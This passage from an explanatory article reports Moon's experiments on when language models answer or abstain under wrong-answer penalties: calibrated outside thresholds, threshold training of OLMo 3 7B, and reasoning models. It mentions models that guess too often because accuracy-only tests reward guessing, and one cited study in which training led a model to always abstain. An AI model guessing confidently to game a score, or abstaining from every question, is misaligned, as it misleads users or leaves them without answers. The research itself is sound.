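Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. A program asks the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer is correct, then converts the response into a probability calibrated on questions with known answers. The program returns the answer only if that probability is above the threshold.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Outside threshold: questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
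|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 0.75 there was no clear difference, and at 0.9 the advantage was small. These results depended on labelled answers from the same collection of questions, and the correction itself failed under a distribution shift. When Moon estimated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at 0.75 than never answering.

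### Broader training and longer reasoning

Training a model to take the penalty into account raises the same problem of generalization. Moon trained a copy of OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, it answered 17 percent of questions, fewer than the 31 percent it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. A copy trained on four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75). This was a single training run that also used more examples, so the variety of thresholds may not fully explain the improvement. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the model went back to answering 93 percent of questions.

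Other training methods have had mixed results. Moon cites one study in which models trained for a single fixed penalty did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. Another study he cites found that reinforcement learning could lead a model to always abstain.

Broader data helps most when the original examples fit both the intended rule and a shortcut, as when the coin was always at the end of the level. It helps less with missing facts, since no collection of text contains every birthday. Kalai and colleagues also show that removing errors from the pretraining text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove the statistical pressure to guess.

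Longer reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Written reasoning also reduced the content effect in syllogisms, probably because the premises contain everything needed to judge the argument.

But reasoning can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. At best it may reveal that the model doesn't know, yet the four leading models that answered too often when wrong answers carried high penalties were all reasoning models. A web search might find the date, but if it doesn't, a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing.
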